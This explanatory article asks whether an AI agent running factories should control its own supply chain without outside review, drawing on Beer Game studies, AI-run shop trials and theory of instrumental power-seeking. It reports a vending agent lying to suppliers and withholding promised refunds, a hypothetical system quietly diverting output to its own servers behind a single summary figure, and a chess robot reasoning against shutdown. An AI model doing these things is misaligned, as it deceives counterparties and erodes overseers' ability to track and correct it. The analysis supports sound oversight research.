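# Should an AI system that runs physical operations control its own supply chain without external review?

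## What does it mean for an AI system to control its own supply chain?

A supply chain is the set of suppliers, stocks, transport and payments through which an operation gets its inputs and delivers its outputs. Companies have used software to run parts of it for decades, mostly by writing rules for a program to apply, such as ordering 2,000 more of a part when stock falls below 500. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) calls such a chain automated, because people still write the rules and make the management decisions. It reserves "autonomous" for a chain in which AI systems forecast, plan and reorder by their own reasoning and adjust as conditions change. An AI system that takes actions like these, rather than only giving advice, is usually called an AI agent.

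An agent that restocks a shop raises familiar questions about cost and error. These questions get harder when the agent also decides, without external review, what it obtains for itself and where its products go.

An invented company, used here as an example, makes power supplies and cooling units for factories and data centres in four plants and stores them in six warehouses. One AI system schedules the machines and moves the stock. Its only target, set by the directors, is to ship as many units on time as possible within a yearly budget. Purchasing staff still choose the suppliers and set the stock levels. The system now asks to take over both tasks, citing eleven days of production that the plants lost last year while waiting for staff. Each month it sends the directors one figure for total output, most recently 40,000 units, with no list of who received them. The missing list matters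 because the system runs on servers at two of the plants, and those servers need the same power supplies and cooling units.

### The steps of a supply decision

A person or a system at this company has to make seven decisions before a customer gets a cooling unit: forecast demand; order copper, fans and circuit boards; choose suppliers; pay them; receive and check the goods; allocate them among plants and customers; and deliver.

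Companies hand forecasting over to AI systems more easily than any other step. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* (Cohen, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a joint statement by 42 researchers and practitioners, describes demand models that draw on hundreds of variables and retrain often. These forecasts do not commit a company to anything. In *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents*, Zhang (2026) argues that the important change comes when an agent places a purchase instead of suggesting one, because that commits the company's money. She reports that AI systems now trigger replenishment orders, select suppliers within preset parameters, reserve stock and in some cases authorise payment.

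Some large buyers have gone further and let AI agree binding terms with suppliers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone do this in more negotiations than any human team could handle. The evidence is thinner for the receipt of goods. SAP's *Autonomous Supply Chain* (2026) describes agents for warehouse replenishment and goods movement that need little human involvement, but SAP sells such software. Cohen and colleagues note that fleets of mobile robots in the warehouses of Amazon and the Chinese retailer JD.com change their routes and tasks as order volumes shift.

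People still control delivery between companies. Josh Medow, who heads the medical shipping company Mercury, told the technology news site TechTarget in March 2026 that he had no near-term plan to let AI act alone where many parties are involved. He gave the example of a delayed flight on a shipment from Boston to London, when someone has to find another carrier, weigh the options for the customer, update the customs broker and warn the recipient. On an ordinary day, an AI system can act alone in most of the seven steps, and probably in all of them at a well-equipped company. The hard cases are unplanned events that require several firms to agree on what to do.

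Few companies go that far. S&P Global's *AI Impact on Employment 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reports that 22% of businesses' AI projects aim at full autonomy, and that only 37% of the past year's projects were live and delivering value. Those figures cover every business use, from translation to fraud detection. For purchasing alone, IBISWorld's *From Automation to Autonomy* cites Deloitte figures showing that about 38% of purchasing chiefs have piloted or deployed generative AI for spending dashboards, 19% for drafting requests to suppliers and 17% for summarising contracts. All of these uses help a person decide. Gartner (2026) surveyed 101 purchasing chiefs and found that individual workers had become more productive, but their teams and companies had yet to see much of the gain.

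None of these figures is a count of companies that let an agent buy unattended, which is the figure needed here. Gartner's fieldwork also ended in February, and agents have improved considerably since. As of late 2026, unattended buying seems to be established for routine orders and for the many small supplier contracts at some large firms, and rare elsewhere. The invented company's system, which combines all seven steps, would go beyond any of the deployments above.

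### Three permissions inside one request

"Let the system choose suppliers and stock levels" sounds like one permission. In practice it can carry three.

In the simplest sense, an AI system controls its supply chain when it has permission to buy the inputs for a task that people set. For example, a company's directors might want 40,000 units, and the system buys the copper and fans to make them. It may buy too much, too late or at too high a price, but the purpose stays fixed, and anyone with the production plan can compare the purchases against it.

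Permission to change the supply network gives a system more control. The system can drop a supplier, sign a new one, build up a stockpile or move work from one plant to another, and the effects outlast any single order. A system can also gradually start making these changes through ordinary buying. Zhang describes a manufacturer whose main supplier of electronic components runs short. The purchasing software, acting within its programmed tolerances, shifts the volume to a second supplier, and the parts arrive on time. But the second supplier has different warranty terms and dispute procedures, and some weeks later the defect rate climbs. The purchasing team then has to work out whether anybody authorised the switch.

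The last permission covers own use, meaning the part of an operation's inputs or outputs that the system uses to run or expand itself. Some own use is normal. A power station drives its pumps with its own electricity, and the invented company's servers need cooling. The amount matters, and so does who sets it. Suppose the servers take 600 of the plants' units in one month and 1,500 in the next. Total output may rise in both months, so the directors will see a better figure each time. Higher stock levels are also ambiguous, since a reserve of circuit boards could be used for customers' orders or for more servers. If the directors grant "control of purchasing" in a single sentence, they also grant own use, probably without having thought about it.

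### Who counts as an external reviewer

External review is a check by a person or body that is outside the system and is not judged by the system's own target. If that target is units shipped, a plant manager whose bonus depends on units shipped does not qualify, and neither does a second AI agent that the company scores on the same figure.

Reviewers who do qualify stand at three distances from the operation:

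- Another department of the same company, such as finance. Its staff know the business and can look at orders every day, but they share an employer with the plants and an interest in good results.
- An independent auditor, meaning an outside firm that examines the records and counts the stock. The company pays its fee and often has a say in what it examines.
- A public authority, which can demand records where the law gives it that power, and which has a duty to people outside the company. It usually knows the plants least and visits them seldom.

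At the hypothetical company, finance could ask for the list of recipients at any time. An auditor could count the units in all six warehouses and compare the total with the shipping papers. An authority would probably ask for information only if a law or a complaint gave it a reason. Any of the three can approve or reject a decision before it takes effect, which is prior approval, or examine it afterwards, which is an audit.

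### Authority and autonomy

Authority is what the system may decide, and autonomy is how independently it decides. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for supply chains, and it is useful because a system can easily have a lot of one and little of the other. The invented company could let its system pick any supplier but have a buyer confirm every choice, which would give it wide authority and little autonomy. Or it could let the system reorder only screws, around the clock and with nobody watching, in which case the system would have a lot of autonomy within a narrow authority.

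The system's request covers authority over suppliers and stock levels, but the stated reason, eleven days lost to waiting, is about autonomy. The directors could recover some of those days by having staff answer faster, without granting any new authority.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several of the autonomy scales that researchers have proposed and notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. The scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) suits purchasing well because its five levels are based on the role left to the user. A company risk scheme, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), has since adopted this scale. The table applies the five levels to one order for 5,000 fans.

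| Level | User's role | How the company buys the fans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A buyer plans the purchase and calls on the system for help, for instance to compare prices. The system orders nothing unless the buyer tells it to. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Buyer and system draft the plan together and divide the work. The buyer can take over at any moment. |
| 3 | Consultant | The system plans and carries out the purchase, and asks the buyer about preferences such as price against delivery date. The buyer can pause it and request changes. |
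| 4 | Approver | The system does the work alone. It stops only when it gets stuck or when the order is of a kind that needs a signature. |
| 5 | Observer | The system buys alone. Staff can read the log and use an emergency off-switch. |

Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision, separate from the system's capability. A very capable model can run at level 1, and a simple program can run at level 5 on a simple task. So proof that a system buys well does not by itself settle which level it should have. They expect the risks of level 5 to outweigh its benefits in most cases, since small errors compound over many steps, though they allow that human intervention can make the result worse when the material is too complex for people to follow. They add that levels 4 and 5 can carry similar risks if the only difference is one easy click of approval.

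They propose that a government agency, a non-profit or a company test an agent privately and certify the highest level at which it may run with a given set of tools in a given setting. Changing the tools could invalidate the certificate. The invented company would have to return to the certifier once its system gained a tool for signing up suppliers.

### Three answers

One answer is that a person should approve every commitment. Purchasing traditionally worked this way, with a buyer approving the order and someone releasing the payment under explicit oversight. This approach is appealing because a named person takes responsibility before payment is made.

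The best-known argument on this side is from Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They rank AI systems by how much control people cede to them, then examine how each level affects values such as accuracy, privacy, security and safety. They find that many risks grow with autonomy (an agent given access to a bank account so that it can shop for its owner could also empty the account) and see no clear benefit at the highest level. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

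Mitchell and colleagues would forbid less than the strict answer does, though. By "fully autonomous" they mean a system that can write and run its own code beyond the constraints people have set, and they favour semi-autonomous systems over it. Their objection doesn't cover an agent that reorders fans from a fixed list of suppliers without a signature. They give reasons for caution, but not a rule that someone must sign every order. In practice companies apply that rule selectively. David Vallejo, who runs SAP's supply chain business, told TechTarget that businesses still want a person to approve decisions that involve several companies and affect promises to customers, while many lesser decisions can run without anyone.

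The purchasing profession's publications mostly take a middle position, which is to let the system act within limits. Zhang, writing in the magazine of the Institute for Supply Management, an American professional body, wants companies to encode spending limits, approved suppliers, substitution rules and triggers for calling a person before an agent places any order. Her examples show that these limits must be exact to prevent disputes. In one, an agent buys a commodity during a price spike, within its programmed tolerance, and the invoices come in 12 percent off the expected cost. The supplier insists that the order was valid, while the buyer argues that the agent was never authorized to buy at such a price.

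In Britain, the Chartered Institute of Procurement & Supply has published GEP's *Governance*, which recommends narrow domains with clear rules and measurable outcomes, a switch to pause the agent, and human validation at critical points. Neither this text nor Zhang's is official policy. Zhang gives her own views, and GEP sells purchasing software. Cohen and colleagues, who are mostly academics, reach a similar view. They expect AI to take over stable, repetitive replenishment and leave exceptions and strategic trade-offs to human planners.

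Joannes Vermorel would let the system run and judge it by results. He is the chief executive of Lokad, which sells such software, so he has an interest in the answer, though he argues his case openly and in some detail. He thinks a supply chain exists to earn the best return on the money invested in it. He therefore considers whoever or whatever makes more profitable decisions to be more intelligent, and thinks software should be compared with the staff a company actually has. He says the software should make every decision on a normal day, without people pressing a button to say "yes, yes, yes", and he expects at least 19 days in 20 to go that way. He answers doubts about trusting a computer this much by pointing out that drivers rely on anti-lock brakes when they are in the most danger.

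In a later Lokad interview, from May 2026, he said that when half a dozen people each adjust an order as it moves through a workflow, it becomes extremely hard to tell who caused a mistake. This is a serious objection to the strict answer, whose main attraction is that somebody is answerable.

Vermorel limits the control he would give software. He wants decisions that others can audit, and he leaves open-ended dealings with suppliers, such as a joint venture or a new train line, to people. Of the three permissions, he clearly grants buying for a set task but leaves much of network change to people. His comparison with a brake is weaker when the system buys for its own use, because a brake doesn't order its own spare parts. And if unattended software buys worse than the staff it replaces, then by his own definition the staff are the more intelligent system.

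## How well do AI systems manage supplies when nobody checks each decision?

The first argument for letting an AI agent buy supplies without approval is speed. The agent can place an order within minutes, which would save the invented company most of the eleven days it lost. It also works at night and on public holidays, and it can give a box of screws as much attention as a copper contract, which a busy buyer rarely does.

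Agents may also choose better order quantities. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run a simulated supply chain and found that the agents met demand at costs up to 80% lower than those of student teams. The same experiments also showed a serious weakness in agents whose orders nobody checks.

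### Four agents in the Beer Game

The simulation is the Beer Game, which business schools have used since the 1960s. Four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player decides only how many cases to order from the next player up the chain. A case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs 1.00. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, the players may not talk, and a shipment takes about two weeks to arrive.

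In the standard version, customers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week from then on. Many teams handle this one increase badly. When wholesalers run short, they order extra, then forget that the beer is still on its way and order extra again the next week. Orders to the factory then surge and collapse, although customers changed their habits only once. Swings in orders grow as they pass from the shop back to the factory, which is called the bullwhip effect.

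Long and colleagues gave each of the four roles to an AI agent and ran each set-up 30 times. They compared the results with games played by more than 100 Georgia Tech students in 12 cohorts. The student teams averaged a cost of 3,207 over 20 weeks. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with no special preparation, averaged 2,142, or 33% less. Agents running on Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, averaged 728, or 77% less. (The paper's appendix lists that result under a different small model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, so it is unclear which model produced it.) When a central agent also passed on each week's customer demand and a budget capped each agent's spending, the cost fell to 652, or 80% less than the students' average.

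A few disastrous games raise the average cost for the student teams. The median team spent only 1,735, and seven of the eleven teams in the average beat GPT-5 mini. Long and colleagues had already left out a twelfth team, whose costs reached 208,920. GPT-5 mini compares well with the student average mainly because it avoided the worst human games. The Qwen result is much stronger, since only one student team did better.

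The humans were students, but that matters less because earlier research found that experienced managers score about the same in this game. However, the students played the classic version, without the shared demand figures that helped the agents reach their 80%. Long and colleagues also report no results for a conventional reorder formula, which many companies would otherwise use, so beating a hurried team of students doesn't show that an agent would beat the software a company already has.

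The choice of model mattered most. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, incurred costs of 7,093, more than twice the human average, and two other models broke the ordering rules in over a quarter of cases. Adjustments that helped one model could hurt another. Long and colleagues reworded the agents' goal from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of backlog and holding costs. This cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%, but their appendix shows that the small Qwen model's costs rose from 728 to 1,236. Giving the models a five-week demand history with an analysis of its volatility greatly helped GPT-4o mini, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with the current week's demand alone. A company that tunes its purchasing agent and then switches to a newer model should probably test the whole set-up again.

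Newer models have replaced all of those in the study, so its averages likely understate what an agent can do in late 2026. It is less clear whether newer models are also more consistent. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick cost 82% less than a larger predecessor, but it was the most erratic of the three newer models that Long and colleagues tested for reliability.

### Why identical games end differently

To measure reliability, Long and colleagues ran a longer game of 25 weeks, again 30 times for each model, with the same customers, rules and instructions every time. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. The standard deviation, a measure of how far runs typically fall from the average, was 45% of the average for GPT-5 mini, 52% for Llama 4 Maverick and 26% for Qwen-3 4B.

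The students were even less consistent, with results ranging from about 1,583 to 14,755 across the six teams that Long and colleagues counted at this length. But those teams were made up of different people, and a company can learn which of its buyers to trust. The same AI model with the same instructions produced both the good runs and the bad ones, so one good month is a less reliable guide to the next.

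Long and colleagues call the pattern behind this the agent bullwhip. When the same game is repeated, orders for a given week differ more from game to game at each step away from the customer. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns differences between weeks within a single game. The table gives invented orders for week 15 in three identical runs.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C | Variance across the runs |
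|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0.67 |
| Wholesaler | 5 | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| Distributor | 2 | 8 | 14 | 24 |

The measure is a ratio of variances:

Ψ = (variance of one stage's orders across runs) ÷ (variance of the orders of the stage below it)

A value above 1 means the variation between runs is growing. The value is 6 ÷ 0.67 = 9 for the wholesaler and 24 ÷ 6 = 4 for the distributor, so the distributor's orders have 9 × 4 = 36 times the variance of the retailer's. All three stages order eight cases on average, so someone who saw only the averages would not notice the problem.

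In the runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly varied from game to game, while the distributor's and factory's varied widely. The variation also grew over time. An order that is slightly too large in week 3 leaves more stock in week 6, which changes that week's order, and so on. The agents' orders did not become more consistent with practice, even though the agents received feedback on their costs.

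Orders in any supply chain vary partly because customer demand changes. To remove that effect, Long and colleagues held demand at four cases a week in every run. Orders still varied more further up the chain, so the agents' own decisions must have caused the variation.

They also derive how fast such noise grows, using a simplified model in which delivery times are fixed and a negative order is allowed. Each stage forecasts demand, multiplies the forecast by a number θ to set a target for its stock, and orders whatever is missing. A second number, λ, is the weight that the forecast gives to the latest order. Noise in one stage's decisions then grows at every further stage by at least the factor

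Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

A common choice for θ is the delivery time plus one. With a delivery time of two weeks and λ = 0.2, θ is 3 and Γ is 1 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 2.6. If each stage adds noise with a variance of 1, the variance of orders is at least 2 at the retailer and at least about 56 at the factory, three stages further up.

Advocates of autonomy could use this formula to make an argument that Long and colleagues do not. If every order waits a week for approval, the delivery time effectively becomes three weeks, θ rises to 4, Γ rises to about 3.3, and the minimum variance at the factory rises from about 56 to about 103. A slow approver who changes nothing therefore makes the chain less stable. But an approver who rejects the most erratic orders would reduce the noise at its source, so the net effect depends on how many of those orders the approver catches and how long approval takes.

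Long and colleagues tried to make the runs more consistent by asking the model 10 and then 100 times for every order and taking the most common answer, but the runs differed about as much as before. They explain that the models lack a stable rule for managing stock and make systematic errors, such as overreacting to a backlog or failing to count goods in transit. Taking the most common answer may not correct such errors, because they can recur in every sample.

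That explains why the orders were bad, but not as well why they varied, since a mistake repeated in every sample should produce the same bad order in every run. Several answers were probably about equally likely, so even the most common of 100 answers changed from run to run. Delays in the supply chain then magnified the remaining differences.

### Retraining and spending caps

Retraining worked much better. Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B play groups of simulated games, compared the costs within each group, and adjusted the model to make the decisions from the lower-cost games more likely. Demand was random in these practice games, while the test used the standard pattern, in which demand rises from four cases to eight. After training, no stage ordered 100 or more cases in any week.

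A spending cap was simpler and did not change the model. It limited each agent's spending to twice the total customer demand, which blocked the panic orders that follow a shortage.

| Qwen-3 4B over 25 weeks | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As supplied | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| With a spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Retrained | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

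Retraining and the cap each roughly halved the variation, but retraining saved more money. Adding the cap to the retrained model helped only a little more. In the 20-week games, the cap cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for the small Qwen model, which had less panic ordering to limit.

These results partly support autonomy, because they suggest that much of the erratic ordering comes from a lack of specialised training and can be fixed. However, each remedy has a condition. The cap depended on knowing total customer demand, which a real company has to forecast. If the forecast is too high, the cap has no effect, and if it is too low, the agent can't respond to a real surge in demand.

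Retraining worked only when a single model learned from all four stages together. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs, the result was worse than with no training. The invented company could easily pool the records of its four plants and six warehouses, but it would have a harder time getting cost figures from its copper supplier.

### Does more autonomy lower costs?

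Long and colleagues compared fully autonomous agents with people in the Beer Game. Trumpler and colleagues used the same game but varied how independently the agents worked. Their version lasted ten weeks, with two peaks in demand and at least four weeks between an order and its delivery.

The researchers wrote five versions of the agents' instructions, one for each of the five levels from operator to observer. In each run, they changed the instructions at one stage and kept the other three at the middle level. They ran each version 12 times at each of the four stages, for a total of 240 runs.

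Agents may not follow their instructions, so the researchers also measured how independently each agent worked. Their autonomy score combines the share of tasks that the agent set for itself with the share that it finished without consulting the user. For example, an agent that sets six of its ten tasks itself and finishes eight without consulting the user has shares of 0.6 and 0.8. If the two are weighted equally, its score is 0.7.

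| Stage | Average cost | Change in cost from no autonomy to full autonomy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€196 | 0.167 |
| Distributor | €211 | −€211 | 0.028 |
| Wholesaler | €190 | +€60 | 0.573 |
| Retailer | €157 | +€68 | 0.018 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if autonomy had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the distributor and the retailer have p-values below that threshold. The changes in the table also rely on extending the fitted line beyond the data, because the autonomy scores ran from 0.33 to 0.97 and most were high. Within that range, the distributor's cost fell by about €135 and the retailer's rose by about €44. Trumpler and colleagues conclude that autonomy is only weakly linked to cost, and that it tends to help the stages near the factory and harm those near the customer.

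They suggest that the upstream stages face more uncertainty, so an agent that plans for itself can contribute more there, while the retailer may benefit from closer human oversight. The experiment can't confirm that oversight would help the retailer, because the simulated user approved every request and gave the agents no new information. It compares agents told to act independently with agents told to ask, and doesn't show whether a competent adviser would have lowered the retailer's costs.

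The retailers also performed badly throughout, meeting only 29% of demand on average despite instructions to keep the service level at 95% or above. The more autonomous ones met less. Deliveries took four weeks and the game lasted only ten, so the retailers had little chance to correct a mistake.

The invented company's plants are at the upstream end of the supply chain, where Trumpler and colleagues found that autonomy was associated with lower average costs. Long and colleagues found the most variation between runs there. Together, these findings suggest that a factory has more to gain from an autonomous agent than a shop does, but also more to lose in a bad run.

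### Shops that spend real money

The Beer Game has only one product, so a simulated agent can't order something useless. Trials with real shops have shown what agents buy when they can buy almost anything.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which one of the company's Claude models ran a small shop out of a refrigerator in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the shelves and, without telling the model, also acted as the wholesaler.

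The agent found suppliers quickly. When an employee asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it located two sellers of Dutch products. It also noticed when stock ran low and reordered. It was much worse at judging what a purchase was worth. Someone offered it $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sell online for $15, and it only promised to keep the request in mind. After employees became interested in tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also gave discount codes to nearly anyone who asked, agreed to stop, and resumed within days.

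By August 2025, the trials had grown to seven vending machines in the offices of several companies, with more than $14,000 in total sales, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

The second phase went much better. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up, reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared and that the business expanded to New York and London. Newer Claude models account for some of the improvement, but Anthropic also let the agent see what it had paid for each item, gave it a browser for comparing suppliers, and made it check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Anthropic considers these required checks among the most effective changes and compares them to the bureaucracy of an ordinary company. Adding an AI manager above the agent seems to have helped little.

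The agent still had gaps in its knowledge. When an engineer asked it to lock in a price for January onions, it was ready to agree on 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides settling any difference from the market price later. A colleague then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans this kind of contract. The sum was only $260, but nobody would have found the problem by looking at profit figures.

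The profitable weeks in the second phase are weaker evidence for unattended buying than they seem. Anthropic deliberately withheld access to a payment system so that the agent would need a person's approval before each purchase.

### A gift shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs put a Claude-based agent named Luna in charge of Andon Market, a San Francisco shop on a three-year lease, with $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the products, set the prices, kept the accounts and scheduled the staff. Within two weeks it had placed large unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. One was for candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

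The founders were right. After five months the shop had taken in about $20,000 in revenue and had a little over $60,000 left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a report in the German retail press. The fees for running Luna, the shop's AI, also came to about $20,000. Luna was charging $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25.

Those figures probably omit some spending. The balance fell by $40,000 despite $20,000 in revenue, which implies spending of about $60,000. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports rent of $7,500 a month, which comes to $37,500 over five months. Rent and AI fees together would come to $57,500, leaving $2,500 for all the stock and the wages of three employees. Andon Labs must be paying some of these bills separately, so the true loss is likely larger than the fall in the balance. Entrepreneur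 put the loss at $62,000 about a month earlier, possibly because it counted differently.

The rent also makes it hard to blame the agent for the whole loss. Sales of $4,000 a month don't cover the rent, and a human manager with the same lease might have lost money too. Andon Labs has no second shop run by a human for comparison.

The company's other trial of 2026 is a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, started in mid-April with a little over $21,000. It began well. It arranged contracts for electricity and internet, obtained permits for handling food and for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to an Associated Press story in Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*

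Everyday ordering went worse. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, four first-aid kits and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of employees, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it missed the order and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. In the first week, according to Andon Labs' own account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff explained that they couldn't cook the eggs, it suggested a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Willison also reports that Mona tried to solve the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling by buying 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

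Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributes the repeat orders to limited memory. A language model can process only a certain amount of text at a time, and once an earlier order drops out of that text, the model can no longer use it. This explains the napkins better than the eggs, because avoiding the egg purchase required only the information that the kitchen had no stove, not a record of earlier orders.

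By May the café had taken in $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left. Landymore blames needless supplies, but gloves and napkins are cheap, and according to the Associated Press, much of the money went on one-time setup costs. If setup had been the main problem, the café's finances should have improved by autumn, but apparently they did not. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café records fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days the fees for the AI match or exceed its revenue.

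Profit also doesn't fully measure how well an agent buys. Republic World reports that in an earlier vending trial, an agent promised customers refunds it never sent and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get better terms. According to etailment, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more money. A company that judged its purchasing agent only by cost might see just the savings until a supplier discovered the lies.

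### How unattended were the shops?

Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers. Other accounts of Andon Market suggest more human involvement. A reporter for the local news site SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), wrote that Luna still needs people to rubber-stamp its decisions. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he almost feels he is running the store, alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to look for something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. Another employee told the New York Times that she has to manage her manager more than usual because Luna forgets things. Andon Labs has also stepped in several times over employment law.

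The agents in the shops would probably have done worse entirely alone, because staff caught some mistakes before they caused losses and worked around others. The best evidence on agents whose orders nobody checked still comes from the Beer Game, a simulation with one product and no real losses.

### From a shop to a factory

The shops show several things that a simulation can't. Agents can find suppliers, open accounts and complete permit applications with little help. But they can also lose track of their own past orders over weeks of trading and buy goods that the business can't use. People will also try to exploit them. Wall Street Journal reporters talked the agent into giving its stock away when Anthropic let them run the vending set-up in their newsroom. A supplier with a weak product would have more reason to manipulate an agent than the reporters did.

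The losses are weak evidence about factories. Luna's AI fees of about $4,000 a month were as large as its sales, but the same fees would come to 10 cents a unit if spread over the invented company's 40,000 units a month. A system for four plants would make more decisions and cost more to run, but the fees would still be small compared with the price of a cooling unit. The shops also had few customers and no settled range of goods, whereas a factory has a production plan and a parts list for every product. A simple check against that list would have stopped the orders for eggs and canned tomatoes.

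Andon Labs also describes the café as a controlled environment for exposing failures, not a commercial venture, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. A test designed this way will expose more mistakes than ordinary trading would. The article's title fits poorly with the café's later figures.

In other ways, a factory is harder to supply. A wrong order for circuit boards may take months to arrive and tie up far more money than surplus bread, which the café could throw away the same evening. A missing fan can stop a production line, whereas unused gloves do no harm. A factory also usually sits several stages away from the final customer, where Long and colleagues found the most erratic orders. The shops bought mostly from retailers and wholesalers and sold directly to the public, so they could hardly have shown an agent bullwhip even if their agents were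 prone to it.

A large company could settle much of this with a controlled trial. It would let an agent buy for some randomly chosen plants or products, leave staff or the existing software to buy for the rest, and compare costs, shortages and the worst months over a year or more. A simulation with students or a single shop in San Francisco can't replace that comparison, and neither can large-scale use alone. Trumpler and colleagues cite Walmart's automated supplier negotiations as a sign of adoption, but give no results.

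The invented company could start such a trial with fans and screws at one plant. The directors would need to run it long enough to see bad months as well as average ones, because GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than twice its average. They would also need to record what the purchases were for. None of the trials described here tested an agent that could order the equipment it runs on. Every agent bought goods for customers, and Andon Labs itself paid for Luna's computing.

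## Why might control over its own inputs be riskier than other decisions?

Decisions about an AI system's own inputs change how much the system can do next, so an error can grow. For example, an agent that buys itself more servers than it needs can use them to take on more of the company's work, which then requires more servers. Most supply decisions only spend what the operation already has, so an agent that overpays for copper loses the money once.

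Control over its own inputs can be risky even if the system's goal isn't hostile. Money, materials, energy and computing power help with almost any task, so a system that searches hard for the best way to reach its target is likely to find plans that start with getting more of them. Philosophers call this an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued because it helps achieve another. The system will gather resources as long as doing so helps more than it hinders reaching the target, and it will ignore any harm the target leaves out. The invented company's target is the number of units shipped on time within a yearly budget, which leaves out a shortage of circuit boards at another firm and the directors' freedom to switch to a different system next year.

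A fixed target weakens the incentive to stockpile but doesn't remove it. A system that has to ship exactly 40,000 units can still make a shortfall slightly less likely by filling a second warehouse with boards, and it has no reason to stop adding more unless they cost it something.

### From a chess robot to a theorem

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early form of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He described "drives" that sufficiently advanced AI systems would have unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, was a robot built only to play chess. The robot would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't play chess while off. More space, time, energy and matter would help it play, and its goal gives no weight to the harm of taking them from others.

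The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis, instrumental convergence. He listed five aims: survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He argued that these raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow sets out and criticises the list in *Instrumental Divergence*.

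Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of part of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their model is a world with a finite number of states. In each state, the agent picks an action, which leads to another state. Every state has a reward, and a full list of these rewards represents a goal. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward.

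They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale when γ is close to 1.

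Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off stays in one state, whose reward averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, its power would be 3/4.

If an agent cares only about which state it ends up in, and it can end up in one state where it is off or three where it is running, then running is best for most goals. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states, and a running state gets the highest reward in 18 of them. In their main result, Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then at least as many rearrangements of any set of rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

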